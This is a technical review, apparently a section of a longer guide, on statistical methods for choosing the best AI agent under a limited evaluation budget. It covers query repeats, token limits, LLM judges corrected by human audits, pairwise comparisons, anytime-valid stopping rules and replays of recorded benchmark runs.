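GittinsEval also assumes that each candidate has a known price that is the same for every query. This is reasonable for short answers, but an agent may spend far more on a hard task than on an easy one. In the HAL records that Srinivasan and Menzies examined, hard queries cost about 1.7 times as much as medium ones.

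GittinsEval treats the candidates as unrelated, so it ignores the benefit of shared queries. If two equally noisy agents get separate queries and one costs ten times as much to run, the best division gives the expensive agent about a third as many runs as the other. But for A and B in the running example, shared queries are better value whatever the ratio of their prices, because the difference between their scores on the same query varies less than either agent's score alone. If A costs ten times as much as B, shared queries give the same precision as separate ones for about 44% of the money.

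### One run on many queries, or several runs on a few

If runs are the only cost, it is better to spend the money on new queries than on repeated runs of the same query, even though an agent may solve a query once and fail it the next time.

For each query, take the difference between A's and B's chances of success. Write σ_Q² for the variance of this difference across queries and σ_R² for the variance that comes from luck on a single run of each agent. With *Q* shared queries and *R* runs of each agent per query, the variance of the difference in their average scores is

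σ_Q²/Q + σ_R²/(QR).

If each agent has *N* = *QR* runs to spend, this equals

(R σ_Q² + σ_R²)/N.

How well run-to-run randomness averages out depends only on the total number of runs. But with that total fixed, repeating queries leaves fewer of them to average over, so the first term grows with *R*, and *R* = 1 is best.

In the running example, the variance on shared queries is 0.1475. Suppose 0.10 of it comes from luck and 0.0475 from differences between queries. The 140 runs that each finalist gets under sequential halving could then be spent in these ways:

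| Runs for each finalist | Chance that A outscores B |
|---|---|
| 140 queries, once each | 94% |
| 70 queries, twice each | 91% |
| 28 queries, five times each | 85% |

When the two agents are very similar, nearly all the noise left after pairing comes from random variation between runs of the same query, by Wang's rule of thumb. The first term is then close to zero, so repeating a query is almost as good as using a new one, though never better.

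### When repeats pay

Repeats become necessary if the pool of queries runs out. Suppose there are only 50 queries and the buyer cares only about those 50. After one run each, only random variation between runs can put A and B in the wrong order, and the chance of ranking them correctly is about 87%. Three runs each raise it to 97%. If the 50 queries are instead a sample of the agent's future work, repeats can't correct for an unrepresentative sample, and even unlimited runs would leave the chance at about 95%.

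Repeats can also pay if each new query is expensive to prepare, for example because an engineer has to build a test environment. If preparing a query costs c_Q and running both agents on it once costs c_R, the best number of runs is about

R = √( (c_Q / c_R) × (σ_R² / σ_Q²) ).

With the variances above, the best number of runs is about three when a query costs four times as much to prepare as to run. A second run becomes worthwhile once preparation costs about as much as running both agents. On a public benchmark where preparation is already paid for, one run per query is best.

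An evaluator who repeats queries should repeat the ones whose results vary. A query that both agents have solved in all four runs doesn't need a fifth. In *Optimal stopping*, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) describes its tool optstop, which cuts such repeats.

### What repeats bought in agentic retrieval

Ning, Li and Kong (2026), in *Agentic RAG Evaluation*, measured this trade-off for agents that answer questions by searching the web. They compared planning four searches before seeing any results with using earlier results to plan later searches. Either way, a model then reads five of the documents found and answers the question.

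An evaluator can repeat the whole search or only the final reading. Ning and colleagues compared three designs that each used about 34 million tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write). The standard error is for the difference between the two ways of searching and is in points of F1, which measures word overlap with the correct answer.

| Questions | Searches per question | Readings per search | Standard error |
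|---|---|---|---|
| 446 | 2 | 1 | 1.03 |
| 298 | 3 | 1 | 1.18 |
| 174 | 2 | 5 | 1.54 |

The design with the most questions was the most precise. To match it, the design with five readings would need about 2.2 times as many tokens. None of the three designs used a single search per question, but a separate test on 48 questions did. In that test, going from one search per question to five cut the standard error from 4.21 to 2.83. Using five times as many questions, with one search each, would be expected to cut it to about 1.88.

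The result is less clear when costs are measured in dollars. More questions still beat more searches per question when search requests cost up to $1 per thousand. But Ning and colleagues couldn't tell whether more questions beat more readings at any search price. Rereading the same documents needs no new searches, and the provider charged less for text it had recently processed.

Making the model less random didn't help either. At a temperature of zero, the least random setting, repeated readings of the same documents gave different answers 3.4% of the time instead of 14.3%, but the standard error was almost the same (2.38 points compared with 2.36). Lowering the temperature also changes the agent being tested, which is a problem if the buyer plans to use another setting.

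The formula for *R* depends on estimates of the two variances, and these estimates can be poor. Ning and colleagues used two searches per question and then five on the same 48 questions. Differences between questions seemed to account for 69.5% of the variance with two searches, but 31.6% with five. A pilot with two runs per query is therefore a weak basis for deciding how many times to repeat each query. The study also covers only one comparison, two sets of questions and one family of models.

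### The limit on a single attempt

The evaluation budget covers all the runs together. A separate token limit caps how much an agent may read and write in one run, and a run that exceeds it counts as a failure. Lowering this limit reduces how much of the budget each run uses, allowing more runs, but it can change which agent is best.

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) tested six models released between May 2025 and March 2026 on five benchmarks, and added earlier AISI results on two cybersecurity benchmarks. It set token limits of 5 to 30 million per attempt on the five main benchmarks, ten to a thousand times the usual limits. Scores on several benchmarks kept rising well beyond the usual limits, and newer models usually reached higher scores at large limits.

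According to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, raising the token limit from 1 million to 10 million improved performance on software tasks by about 25%. In cybersecurity, AISI estimated that one recent model had an 80% success rate on tasks that would take a skilled person about 40 minutes when its limit was 2.5 million tokens. With a limit of 50 million, it had the same success rate on tasks that would take about four hours. The gap between newer and older models also widened as the limit increased.

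A low limit can therefore favor an older agent that works quickly over a newer one that would solve more tasks with a higher limit, and extra runs at the same low limit won't reveal the mistake. Using a low limit in the early rounds of an elimination method is also risky because it may remove the agents that benefit most from longer attempts.

On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, by contrast, every model stopped improving within its usual limit. Part of the improvement on other benchmarks may also depend on how McFadyen and colleagues ran the tests. They let models submit up to 999 answers per attempt and, in one version, told them whether each answer was correct, feedback that an agent fixing a customer's software may not get.

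The safest limit to use when choosing an agent is the one it will have in deployment. If that limit is uncertain, one run at a high limit also shows whether the agent would have succeeded at each lower limit, as long as the agent doesn't adjust its pace to the limit. But if the high limit triples the average price of a run, a budget for 480 runs covers only 160.

On difficult cybersecurity challenges, AISI found that the cost per success first falls and then rises as the limit on each attempt grows. At very low limits almost no attempts succeed, and at very high limits much of the money is spent on attempts that have already gone wrong. The limit with the lowest cost per success is a sensible choice for measuring capability cheaply, but it may differ between agents, so a limit chosen for one may be unfair to another.

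### An AI judge with a few human audits

Even a completed run can get the wrong grade. Using a language model to judge written answers costs far less than using a person, but the model may score long answers or a particular style too highly. This bias can change the order of the agents only if it raises some agents' scores more than others.

In *Best Arm Identification with LLM Judges and Limited Human Audits*, Ao, Chen and colleagues (2026) prove that judge scores alone cannot solve this, however many are collected. In their example, the judge gives each agent half zeros and half ones, whether the agents' true means are 0.6 and 0.4 or 0.4 and 0.6. Any rule based only on these scores must therefore choose the wrong agent at least half the time in one of the two cases.

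Their solution is to have people audit some of the answers and use the audits to correct the judge. For each agent,

corrected mean = average judge score + average of [ (1/π) × (human score − judge score) ].

The term in square brackets counts as zero for unaudited answers, and π is the probability of auditing a given answer. This weights the judge's errors by inverse probability, the same method that corrects for a non-random choice of queries.

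Suppose the judge passes 70 of A's 100 answers and 75 of B's. People audit each answer with probability 0.2, or about 20 per agent. They find no errors in A's grades, but they find that the judge wrongly passed two of B's answers. Each error counts as five because only about a fifth of the answers are audited, so B's corrected mean is 0.75 − 10/100 = 0.65, below A's 0.70. But the correction rests on two answers and has a standard error of about 0.07, so this alone is weak evidence that A is better.

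To get more from each audit, Ao and colleagues make the probability of auditing an answer proportional to the square root of the judge's expected squared error on that answer. If the judge is wrong about 1% of English answers and 16% of answers in other languages, an answer in another language is four times as likely to be audited as an English one. Every answer has some chance of being audited, and the evaluator records that chance.

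The PP-LUCB algorithm repeatedly tests the current leader and the rival that could most plausibly overtake it. It stops when the leader's plausible range lies entirely above every other candidate's.

### How much the audits save

Ao and colleagues ran simulations with four candidates, where an audit cost 20 times as much as a judge's score. Concentrating audits where the judge was least reliable roughly halved the total cost compared with auditing 10% of answers at random. They also report that using the judge alone never found the best candidate. But the judge had the same bias towards every candidate, which shouldn't change their order, so that result isn't good evidence of the problem they proved.

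*Designing Service Systems from Textual Evidence* (Ao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested the method on real language models that classify customer-support tickets. The method picked the best model in all 40 trials and cut audit costs by 90%.

The saving depends on how often the judge is wrong. The figures here are for an agent with a true success rate of 0.70 and exclude the cost of producing the answers. The judge costs $0.01 per answer and a human costs $0.20, the prices that Ao and colleagues use as typical. If the judge is wrong 10% of the time, the best plan is for humans to audit about 21% of the answers at random, which costs 27% less than human grading alone for the same precision. If the judge is wrong 2% of the time, humans audit about 7% and the cost is 73% lower. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) likewise finds that a corrected judge can be more precise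 than human grading alone, but only under some conditions, and that the correction requires human-labeled data.

For agents, how many answers a person should check depends on the price of a run. If a run costs $2 and a human check costs $0.20, the evaluator should check every answer, because a run is too expensive to leave with an unreliable grade. If a human check takes half an hour and costs $20, and the judge is wrong 10% of the time, the best plan is to check about 30% of runs.

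Human checks are still needed with several AI judges, since the judges may share the same errors. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) tested a related method with biased judges, judges whose errors were strongly correlated, and judges that all failed on the same 8% of items. The method's error guarantee held in all three cases because it relies on random human audits, and more accurate judges only reduce the number of audits needed.

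PP-LUCB can require a lot of testing before its guarantee applies. In a later simulation by Ao and colleagues with four candidates, none of the 1,000 repetitions had stopped after 2,000 rounds. An evaluator with 480 runs can still pick the candidate with the highest corrected mean once the runs are used up, but shouldn't expect the algorithm to certify the choice.

Audits need fewer human labels when one label can grade every candidate. Ao and colleagues tested four combinations of model and prompt on 385 messages from bank customers, where each label gave the customer's true intent. All four gave the same answer on 338 messages. Finding a candidate within one percentage point of the best took an average of 222 labels when messages were chosen at random, 28 when only disagreements were labeled, and 24 with a more elaborate rule that also used the models' confidence. With long written answers,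 an audit usually covers only one agent's work, so this saving disappears.

### Asking which of two answers is better

People often find it easier to say which of two answers is better than to score each one. With such comparisons, the evaluator chooses a pair of agents and a query, runs both agents on the query, and asks a person which answer they prefer.

*Cost-Aware Best Arm Identification via Dueling Feedback* (Gharat, Karamchandani and Nair, 2026) studies which pairs to compare when models have different prices. It shows that the cheapest way to rule out a weak model may be to compare it with a model other than the best one. Suppose people prefer A to H 80% of the time and B to H 75% of the time, and an answer costs $10 from A but $1 from B or H. Each comparison of H with A gives more information than one with B, but costs $11 instead of $2. By the paper's formula, ruling out H by comparing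 it with B costs a little over a quarter as much as comparing it with A.

The algorithm estimates the preference rates as it goes and uses them to decide which comparisons to make. On data from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare answers from anonymous models, it cost less than a version that ignored prices. The proof that its cost is the lowest possible applies only as the allowed error probability approaches zero.

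Basu Roy Chowdhury, Kidambi and colleagues (2026), in *Sample Efficient Ranking of Language Models Using Pairwise Comparisons*, choose the query as well. For each pair of models, their method gives each model a running total that starts at 1. Each judgment multiplies the preferred model's total by a number above 1 and the other's by a number below 1. The first model whose total reaches 20 wins, which keeps the chance of naming the worse model at or below 5%. With multipliers of 1.5 and 0.5, a model preferred in all of the first eight judgments wins.

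A language model predicts how people will judge each query, and the method favors queries likely to produce a clear preference. When the method selects queries for evidence in favor of one model, it is about 1.6 times as likely, with the same multipliers, to draw a query on which 90% of people would prefer that model as one on which opinion is evenly split. Weights correct for this uneven selection, so bad predictions slow the comparison, but the 5% guarantee still holds.

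Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues report accurate rankings of language models using about 7–22% of the full evaluation budget. Ranking every model takes more comparisons than finding the best one. Ranking eight agents can take 16 or more pairwise comparisons, while a knockout tournament finds the winner in seven.

There may be no winner, though, because people could prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Gharat and colleagues assume that one model beats every other and checked this on real data, but an evaluator can't be sure in advance that it holds for new agents.

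The agent that people prefer more often can have a lower mean score. Suppose B scores 0.8 on every query, while A scores 0.9 on 60% of queries and 0.2 on the rest. A wins 60% of the comparisons, but its mean score is 0.62 and B's is 0.80. This can't happen with pass/fail scores, because the agent that wins more of the queries that only one agent passes always has the higher success rate. For work where quality varies by degree, the evaluator should also ask reviewers how much better the preferred answer is.

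## When to stop, and how sure the choice is

An evaluator with a fixed budget stops when the budget runs out and picks the leading agent. In the running example, sequential halving with shared queries picks A about 90% of the time, but the evaluator can't know that figure because it depends on the true success rates. Testing to a fixed confidence instead guarantees, for example, that the error probability is at most 5%, but if two agents are nearly tied, this may require far more testing than the budget allows.

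*Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing* (Arviv, Greenewald and colleagues, 2026) criticizes best-arm methods for often using up their budget before they reach the desired reliability. GittinsEval's stopping rule, which ends testing when another batch costs more than it is likely to be worth, doesn't certify the winner either. This matters if the result has to convince a customer or a regulator, but a team that must choose an agent anyway may be content with the most likely winner.

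### Why repeated checks inflate errors

Running an ordinary significance test after every query and stopping as soon as the p-value falls below 0.05 raises the chance of declaring a false winner above 5%. The 5% rate applies only to a single test at a sample size fixed in advance. Each additional test is another opportunity for a random difference between agents to look significant, and the evaluator stops as soon as one does.

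Suppose two agents are equally good, and the evaluator applies an exact test to the queries on which they disagree. If the evaluator tests once, after 20 such queries, the chance of declaring a false winner is 4%. Testing after each of the 20 raises this to 11%. With an ordinary test and no limit on the number of queries, the evaluator would be certain to declare a false winner eventually.

Medical researchers encountered this problem decades ago. *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis* (Gluud and Thorlund, 2025) recounts how McPherson showed that testing a trial's results for significance ten times, without adjusting the threshold, raises the false-positive rate from 5% to nearly 20%. Using a significance threshold of 1.07% for each test brings the rate back to 5%.

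People look at leaderboards many more than ten times. In *Rank Confidence Sequences*, Khosravi and Huo (2026) simulated six equally accurate models answering 2,000 questions, with 200 looks along the way. Even with a correction for comparing many pairs, ordinary methods produced at least one false result about the ranking in 30% to 51% of runs, depending on the test. With one planned look, the same methods produced a false result in less than 4% of runs.

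One solution is to decide in advance when to look at the results and use a stricter threshold each time, as McPherson did. Arviv and colleagues apply this approach to models that answer questions about images. Their first look comes after 600 examples, more than the whole budget in the running example, and they don't correct for comparing several models at once. The other solution is an anytime-valid test, whose error guarantee holds however often the evaluator looks and whenever testing stops.

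### Betting against each agent

*Anytime-Valid Model Evaluation with Selective Queries* (Kuang and Xia, 2026) presents PACE, an anytime-valid method for finding the best *K* models. With *K* = 1, it looks for the single best agent.

PACE then keeps one imaginary betting account per agent. B's account, for example, tests the hypothesis that B is the best agent, or tied for best. It starts with $1 and bets on each new query that B will do worse than its rivals. After each query, the balance changes to

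new balance = old balance × (1 + λ × payoff),

where λ is the fraction staked. If A is the only rival ahead of B so far, the payoff is A's score minus B's. With a stake of one third, the account changes as follows:

| Result on the query | Payoff | B's account |
|---|---|---|
| A succeeds, B fails | +1 | multiplied by 4/3 |
| Both succeed or both fail | 0 | unchanged |
| B succeeds, A fails | −1 | multiplied by 2/3 |

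If B really is the best agent, the payoff averages zero or less. An account that starts at $1 then has an expected value of at most $1, so its chance of holding $20 at any given time is at most 1 in 20. Ville's inequality (1939) extends this bound to the chance of *ever* reaching $20. In general, the chance of ever reaching 1/α is at most α. PACE therefore rules B out when the account reaches 1/α, which is $20 for an error probability of 5%, and stops when only one agent is left.

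PACE does not need to correct for keeping eight accounts. It can choose the wrong agent only if it rules out the best one, so the error guarantee has to hold only for the best agent's account. Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues use the same principle for pairwise preferences, with running totals that also stop at 20.

When several rivals are ahead of an agent, PACE bets on a weighted average of them. To find the weights, it makes the smallest change to the observed scores (in total squared distance) that would put the agent on top. Suppose the observed scores match the true success rates. For D, PACE would raise its score from 0.50 to 0.617, lower A by 0.083 and B by 0.033 to the same level, and leave C at 0.60. The weights are proportional to the drops, so the payoff is 0.71 times A's score plus 0.29 times B's, minus D's. All these scores come from the same query, so the bet also benefits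 from paired differences.

The stake is never more than half the account. PACE picks the fraction that would have earned the most on earlier payoffs, with a penalty on large bets. It must fix the stake and the weights before it receives the new scores, because otherwise the evaluator could bet on results already known.

PACE also selects which agents attempt the next query. With *K* = 1, it usually runs the current leader and every agent it has not yet ruled out. Once D to H are ruled out, most queries go only to A, B and C. But on query *t*, PACE runs all eight agents with probability 1/√*t*, to keep every estimate up to date. About 19 of the first 100 queries therefore go to all eight agents, which adds noticeable expense when each run costs several dollars.

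### How long a certificate takes

In the running example, a stake of one third is the best fixed stake for B's account. A wins 10% of queries outright and B wins 5%, so the logarithm of the balance grows on average by

0.10 × ln(4/3) + 0.05 × ln(2/3) ≈ 0.0085 per query.

Reaching $20 requires a total growth of ln 20 ≈ 3.0, which takes between 350 and 390 shared queries on average. That would take more than 700 runs for A and B alone, and PACE also has to estimate the right stake along the way. Ruling out H takes only about 22 to 25 queries if A and H fail on unrelated queries and the evaluator bets half the account on A. With 480 runs, the evaluator can therefore expect to certify that the weakest agents are not the best, but usually cannot certify that A is the best.

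Kuang and Xia tested PACE on language models rather than agents, and looked for the top five rather than the best one. They took 15 models at evenly spaced ranks from the 395 on the Open LLM Leaderboard and repeated the test 100 times on each of six benchmarks. PACE found the right five every time. The table compares it with Khosravi and Huo's method, which stops testing each model once it is certain to be in or out of the top five.

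| Benchmark | Gap between fifth and sixth | PACE, average runs | Khosravi and Huo, average runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 10.4 points | 1,576 | 2,451 |
| TruthfulQA | 1.6 points | 14,214 | 22,894 |
| MMLU | 1.0 point | 52,630 | 83,441 |

Across all six benchmarks, PACE needed 35.5% to 38.4% fewer runs. But even the easiest case took about 105 runs per model, nearly twice the average of 60 per agent in the running example.

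As in any paired comparison, models take fewer runs to separate when their results are correlated. In a simulation with 12 models and a five-point gap between third and fourth place, PACE needed 5,659 runs to identify the top three when the models' results were independent and 1,616 when they were strongly correlated.

Separating nearly tied models can take many questions. Kuang and Xia used the 20 highest-scoring models on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most likely continuation of a text. The fifth-best model answered only six more of the 10,042 questions correctly than the sixth. The version of PACE that runs every model on every question needed an average of 2.14 million questions, drawn with replacement, to find the top five.

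At an exact tie, no method with a guarantee of this kind is sure to stop. Kuang and Xia prove that if the allowed error probability is 5%, the chance of ever stopping is at most 10%. This is because a tiny change to the scores could make either agent the right answer. A method that often stopped at the tie would also often stop after either change, and would be wrong too often in at least one of the two cases.

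Being free to stop at any time requires stronger evidence, even when the gap is larger. Kotawala found that an anytime-valid threshold multiplied the number of questions needed on MMLU-Pro by about 2.15. One pair of models, 1.88 points apart, had an ordinary p-value of 0.00006 and still didn't meet the threshold. Khosravi and Huo report a smaller loss. Halfway through a fixed benchmark, their method confirmed about as many comparisons as the strongest ordinary method on five of six benchmarks, though ordinary methods do better at an early planned check. Their method accounts for the limited number of questions in a benchmark, which means the remaining ones can change the final scores less as testing continues.

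These guarantees allow the evaluator to choose agents adaptively, but not queries. Kuang and Xia assume that questions are independent random draws, and Khosravi and Huo state that items must not be chosen adaptively. If the evaluator filters the query pool before testing starts and then draws from it at random, the certificate is valid for the filtered pool, where the best agent may differ from the best on the full pool.

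An evaluator with a hard budget can stop as soon as a choice is certified and skip the remaining runs. If the budget runs out first, the evaluator picks the highest-scoring agent and reports that the choice is uncertified.

### What optstop's stopping rules certify

The UK AI Security Institute's tool optstop instead checks whether the estimate of one agent's score is precise enough. As *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) describes, the tool tracks a credible interval, the range that contains the score with a stated probability under a statistical model. It does this for repeated runs of a single query and for each combination of model and task as a whole.

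Testing stops under either of two rules:

- Under the precision rule, the 97% credible interval has become narrower than a chosen width. A width of 0.05 means within 2.5 percentage points either way.
- Under the stabilization rule, the interval has almost stopped shrinking, so more runs would add little.

If neither rule applies, the full planned evaluation runs. When the estimated success rate is below 1%, optstop treats the interval as five times its actual width, because stopping early could miss a rare success that matters for safety.

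Pilditch tested optstop in nine settings where models answered single questions or wrote texts, mostly with 200 queries repeated ten times each. Optstop cut 57% to 97% of the planned runs, and 59% to 84% when scores were pass/fail. Scores from the shortened evaluations differed from the full ones by 0.006 on average on a scale from 0 to 1, and by at most 0.022. These reductions are relative to a plan with ten repeats per query, so an evaluator who runs each query once has much less to cut.

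A narrow interval can still miss the true score. In one of Pilditch's simulations, intervals that should have contained the true score 94% of the time did so about 80% of the time. Pilditch says the rules target the interval's width, not its accuracy. A stop under the stabilization rule doesn't guarantee the chosen width either, so the evaluator should check which rule applied. AISI says optstop records the reason for every stop. Optstop can also run in a "shadow mode" that completes the evaluation and reports what early stopping would have saved.

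Neither rule certifies that one agent is better than another. If A's and B's scores are each known to within 2.5 points, their ranges still touch when the scores are five points apart. Estimating each score this precisely also takes many more queries than ranking the agents. By the usual formula, estimating the score of an agent that solves 70% of queries to within 2.5 points, with 97% confidence, takes about 1,580 separate queries, while 160 queries given to both agents are enough to put A and B in the right order 95% of the time. In addition, optstop needs queries in random order. Pilditch warns that choosing them adaptively may invalidate the stopping decisions, so optstop doesn't combine safely with the selection rules described earlier.

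### The smallest gap a benchmark can resolve

On a small benchmark, even running every query may not be enough to confirm a difference between two agents. To reach significance at the 5% level in the exact McNemar test, the usual test for paired pass/fail results, one agent must pass at least six queries that the other fails, even if the reverse never happens. The observed gap on a benchmark of *n* queries must therefore be at least 6/*n*, which is the 12.5-point floor described earlier for 48 queries.

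The floor assumes a perfect record. Every win by the weaker agent raises the gap that the stronger one needs:

| Queries won only by the weaker agent | Wins the stronger agent needs | Smallest gap on 48 queries |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 12.5 points |
| 1 | 8 | 14.6 points |
| 2 | 10 | 16.7 points |
| 3 | 12 | 18.8 points |
| 5 | 15 | 20.8 points |

Srinivasan and Menzies calculate the floor for six other benchmarks in HAL's records. It is 2.0 points for USACO (307 programming problems) and 3.6 for GAIA (165 questions), but 12.0 for TAU-bench Airline (50 tasks) and 18.2 for AssistantBench (33 tasks).

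Testing several rivals raises the minimum lead again. If the claim is that the leader beats each of seven others, a simple correction divides the 5% threshold by seven. The leader then needs at least nine wins against each rival instead of six, which is a lead of 18.8 points on 48 queries. Anytime-valid testing also raises the minimum. With two agents, PACE needs at least ten discordant queries, all won by the same agent. The first determines which agent to bet on, the second carries no stake, and turning $1 into $20 then takes eight wins at the maximum stake.

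The floor applies to claims about the wider population of queries that the benchmark samples. Kotawala points out that if the evaluator cares only about the benchmark's own queries, the gap on them is fixed and needs no test. This reasoning requires scores free of random variation between runs, so most agents would need to be run repeatedly. The floor limits only what the evaluator can prove, but an agent that wins three discordant queries to none is still the better choice.

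### Reporting a near-tie

Suppose that sequential halving ends with agents A and B compared on 140 shared queries. In a typical result, A alone solves 14 of them and B alone solves 7. The exact test gives a p-value of 0.19. A is the right choice on this evidence, but the evidence is too weak to report simply that A is better.

A useful report starts with the observed gap, here five points, and the split of discordant queries. A 95% interval for the gap runs from about −1.4 to 11.4 points, so B may be slightly better. The evaluator should also state the number of queries and whether testing stopped at a planned point.

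Kotawala recommends also reporting how large a gap the test could have detected. With these 140 queries, a test at the 5% significance level has an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of about 9.1 points. Detecting a five-point gap with the same reliability would take 463 queries. The evaluation therefore had 30% of the queries it needed, a fraction Kotawala calls the resolution ratio. A ratio below 1 means that the benchmark is too small to detect a gap of this size reliably, not that the agents are equal.

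Showing that two agents *are* practically equal requires its own evidence. Arviv and colleagues include a stopping rule for this, which ends testing when the difference falls within a margin set in advance. If the buyer wouldn't care about a difference of less than three points, the 95% interval would have to fit inside that margin. Even if A and B tied overall and disagreed on 15% of queries, that would take about 640 shared queries, which is more than a budget of 480 runs allows.

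With more than two contenders, the evaluator can list every agent that the test cannot separate from the leader. Srinivasan and Menzies do this for HAL's small version of SWE-bench Verified, where many comparisons remain unresolved. The test could not separate the leader, whose pass cost $170.78, from an agent that cost $34.16 and scored 14.6 points lower. The buyer might reasonably pick the cheaper agent or pay for more testing of those two. But when the benchmark is small, a list like this can include agents that are much worse than the leader.

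Khosravi and Huo instead give each model a range of possible ranks and group the models into tiers. A model in the second tier has at least one other model certified as better, and a model in the third has at least two. The top tier also includes any model that the data cannot yet separate from the others, so being in it doesn't by itself show that a model is among the best. Halfway through the ARC-Challenge science questions, the 20 best models formed an average of only 1.1 tiers, so nearly all of them were still in the top one.

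A near-tie between the best agents matters little for the choice, because the simple regret is small whichever one the evaluator picks. The evaluator can then reasonably choose between them on price, speed or ease of use.

### The winner's inflated score

Choosing the agent with the highest score also makes that score misleading. Suppose eight agents all have a true success rate of 0.60, and each attempts 60 separate queries. The standard error of each score is √(0.60 × 0.40/60) = 0.063. The highest of eight independent draws from a bell curve lies on average 1.42 standard deviations above the center, so the expected top score is

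0.60 + 1.42 × 0.063 ≈ 0.69.

The evaluator would report 69% for an agent that succeeds 60% of the time. Each run is unbiased, but the winner is the agent that had the best luck, and that luck raises its score.

The effect is smaller when one agent is truly better, because that agent needs less luck to win. In the running example, the top score under an equal split averages about 0.72, while the chosen agent's true success rate averages about 0.68. Giving the agents the same queries also reduces the effect, because they then share much of their luck. If the eight equal agents' results were correlated as strongly as A's and B's, the expected top score would fall from 0.69 to about 0.65.

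Stopping early has a similar effect. An evaluator who stops as soon as the leader is far enough ahead tends to stop just after the leader has had a lucky run, so the reported gap may be too large even if the certificate is valid.

The remedy is to run the winner on fresh queries, drawn at random from the same pool, and to report only that score. These queries played no part in choosing the winner, so on average the score equals its true success rate. Averaging the old and fresh scores brings back part of the upward bias. In the example of eight equal agents, the winner's combined score over 60 old and 60 fresh queries would average about 0.645.

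Scoring the winner on fresh queries uses runs that could have helped choose it. At a success rate of 0.60, sixty runs, an eighth of the 480-run budget, give a score with a standard error of about six points, and reducing that to five points takes about 96 runs. If the evaluator only has to choose an agent and nobody will rely on the score, the runs are better used to compare the finalists. If the pool has no unused queries, rerunning the winner on the old ones removes the effect of lucky earlier runs, but the score may still be too high because those queries happen to suit the winner.

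An evaluator shouldn't compare the winner's fresh score with the other agents' old ones. Among eight equal agents, the runner-up's inflated score on its original 60 queries averages about 0.65, while the winner's fresh score averages 0.60. The runner-up would seem five points better, and the evaluator might switch agents for no reason. To reconsider the choice, the evaluator has to run both agents on the fresh queries.

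## What tests on recorded agent runs have found

Much of the evidence so far comes from language models answering single questions. Agents are harder to test cheaply, because one run can cost several dollars, its price is unknown until it ends, and many benchmarks have only about 50 queries. Four studies from 2026 tested ways to evaluate agents with fewer runs, mostly by replaying scores others had recorded.

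### Halving, random queries and filtering on the same records

Srinivasan and Menzies ran the study closest to the problem of choosing an agent on a budget. They extracted 58,197 records, each of one agent attempting one query, from HAL's public archives. They dropped four of the 11 benchmarks because the scores or token counts were incomplete. The other seven gave complete score matrices with 262 agent passes and 20,633 cells. The logs also list the tokens used, so they could calculate what each run would cost at one common set of prices.

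Their simulated evaluator buys one cell at a time, pays the recorded cost and sees the recorded score. When the money runs out, it recommends the highest-scoring agent that seems affordable. Affordable means that running the agent on the whole benchmark costs less than a cap, and each simulation used three caps, from strict to none. The main policies were:

- Successive halving, which gives each remaining agent the same amount of money in a round, instead of the same number of runs, and then drops the lower-scoring half.
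- Random queries, which runs every agent on each query drawn.
- The mid-range filter, which spends 10% of the budget on random cells to estimate pass rates and then prefers queries that 30–70% of agents solve.
- Distance to Heaven (D2H), which favors the agents closest to an ideal of perfect accuracy at no cost and runs them on random queries.

The table shows how much each policy had to spend before 80% of its recommendations were acceptable.

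| Benchmark | Agents | Queries | Halving | Random queries | Mid-range filter | D2H |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified Mini | 34 | 48 | $354 | $756 | $655 | $379 |
| USACO | 15 | 307 | $73 | $73 | $83 | $174 |
| SciCode | 38 | 65 | $25 | $25 | $25 | $25 |
| CORE-Bench | 61 | 45 | $744 | $1,292 | $1,529 | $932 |
| GAIA | 35 | 165 | $1,172 | not reached | $4,175 | $1,214 |
| TAU-bench Airline | 47 | 50 | $156 | $235 | $219 | $161 |
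| AssistantBench | 32 | 33 | $82 | $201 | $158 | $140 |

On SWE-bench Verified Mini, the small set of software-repair tasks, halving reached the target for $353.62, which is 6.55% of the $5,399.89 cost of complete testing. At an average of $3.31 per run, $353.62 pays for about 107 runs, or roughly three per agent. Random queries needed $755.98 and the mid-range filter $655.06. A fifth policy needed $942.20. It used each agent's model, provider and prices to predict which agents would do well, then bought complete passes.

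Three runs per agent is far too few to find the best of 34, so the result must depend largely on what counts as an acceptable recommendation.

### What counted as a good choice

Srinivasan and Menzies counted any affordable agent as a correct choice if a significance test could not distinguish it from the best affordable one. For example, when the cost cap was just high enough to include the leader on SWE-bench Verified Mini, four cheaper agents also qualified, including one that scored 14.6 points lower. Such statistical ties are common on small benchmarks.

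Ties are also common among the agents that a buyer would consider. Srinivasan and Menzies listed, for each benchmark, the agents for which no cheaper agent scored as well or better. Each step up this list, called the accuracy–cost frontier, leads to an agent that costs more and scores higher. On 27 of the 35 steps across the seven benchmarks, the test could not confirm that the more expensive agent was more accurate. USACO, with 307 queries, was the only benchmark where it confirmed a gain in accuracy at every step. These ties don't show that the agents are equally good. On SWE-bench Verified Mini, the data could rule out a difference of more than 10 points for only 4.8% of pairs.

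On SciCode and AssistantBench, the test could not distinguish between any two agents, so every affordable agent counted as a good choice. Halving's lead on AssistantBench therefore reflects how well it estimated costs, not accuracy. On SciCode, all four policies in the table passed at the smallest budget tried, so their costs are identical.

A stricter measure counts a recommendation as correct only if the agent has the highest recorded score among affordable agents. The next table shows halving's results on this measure with a quarter of the full budget. The shortfall is the average distance below the best affordable agent's score.

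| Benchmark | Picked the exact best | Average shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified Mini | 60.5% | 1.4 points |
| USACO | 91.3% | 0.5 points |
| SciCode | 99.7% | 0.0 points |
| CORE-Bench | 58.3% | 3.2 points |
| GAIA | 79.3% | 0.8 points |
| TAU-bench Airline | 58.0% | 2.5 points |
| AssistantBench | 74.8% | 0.8 points |

On SWE-bench Verified Mini, a quarter of the budget costs about $1,350, nearly four times what halving needed to reach the looser target. Spending that much still missed the exact best agent in about two cases out of five, but the average shortfall was 1.4 points, less than one query out of 48, so most of the misses were small. This is a fairly good result for a buyer who cares about simple regret, but not for one who needs to identify the best agent.

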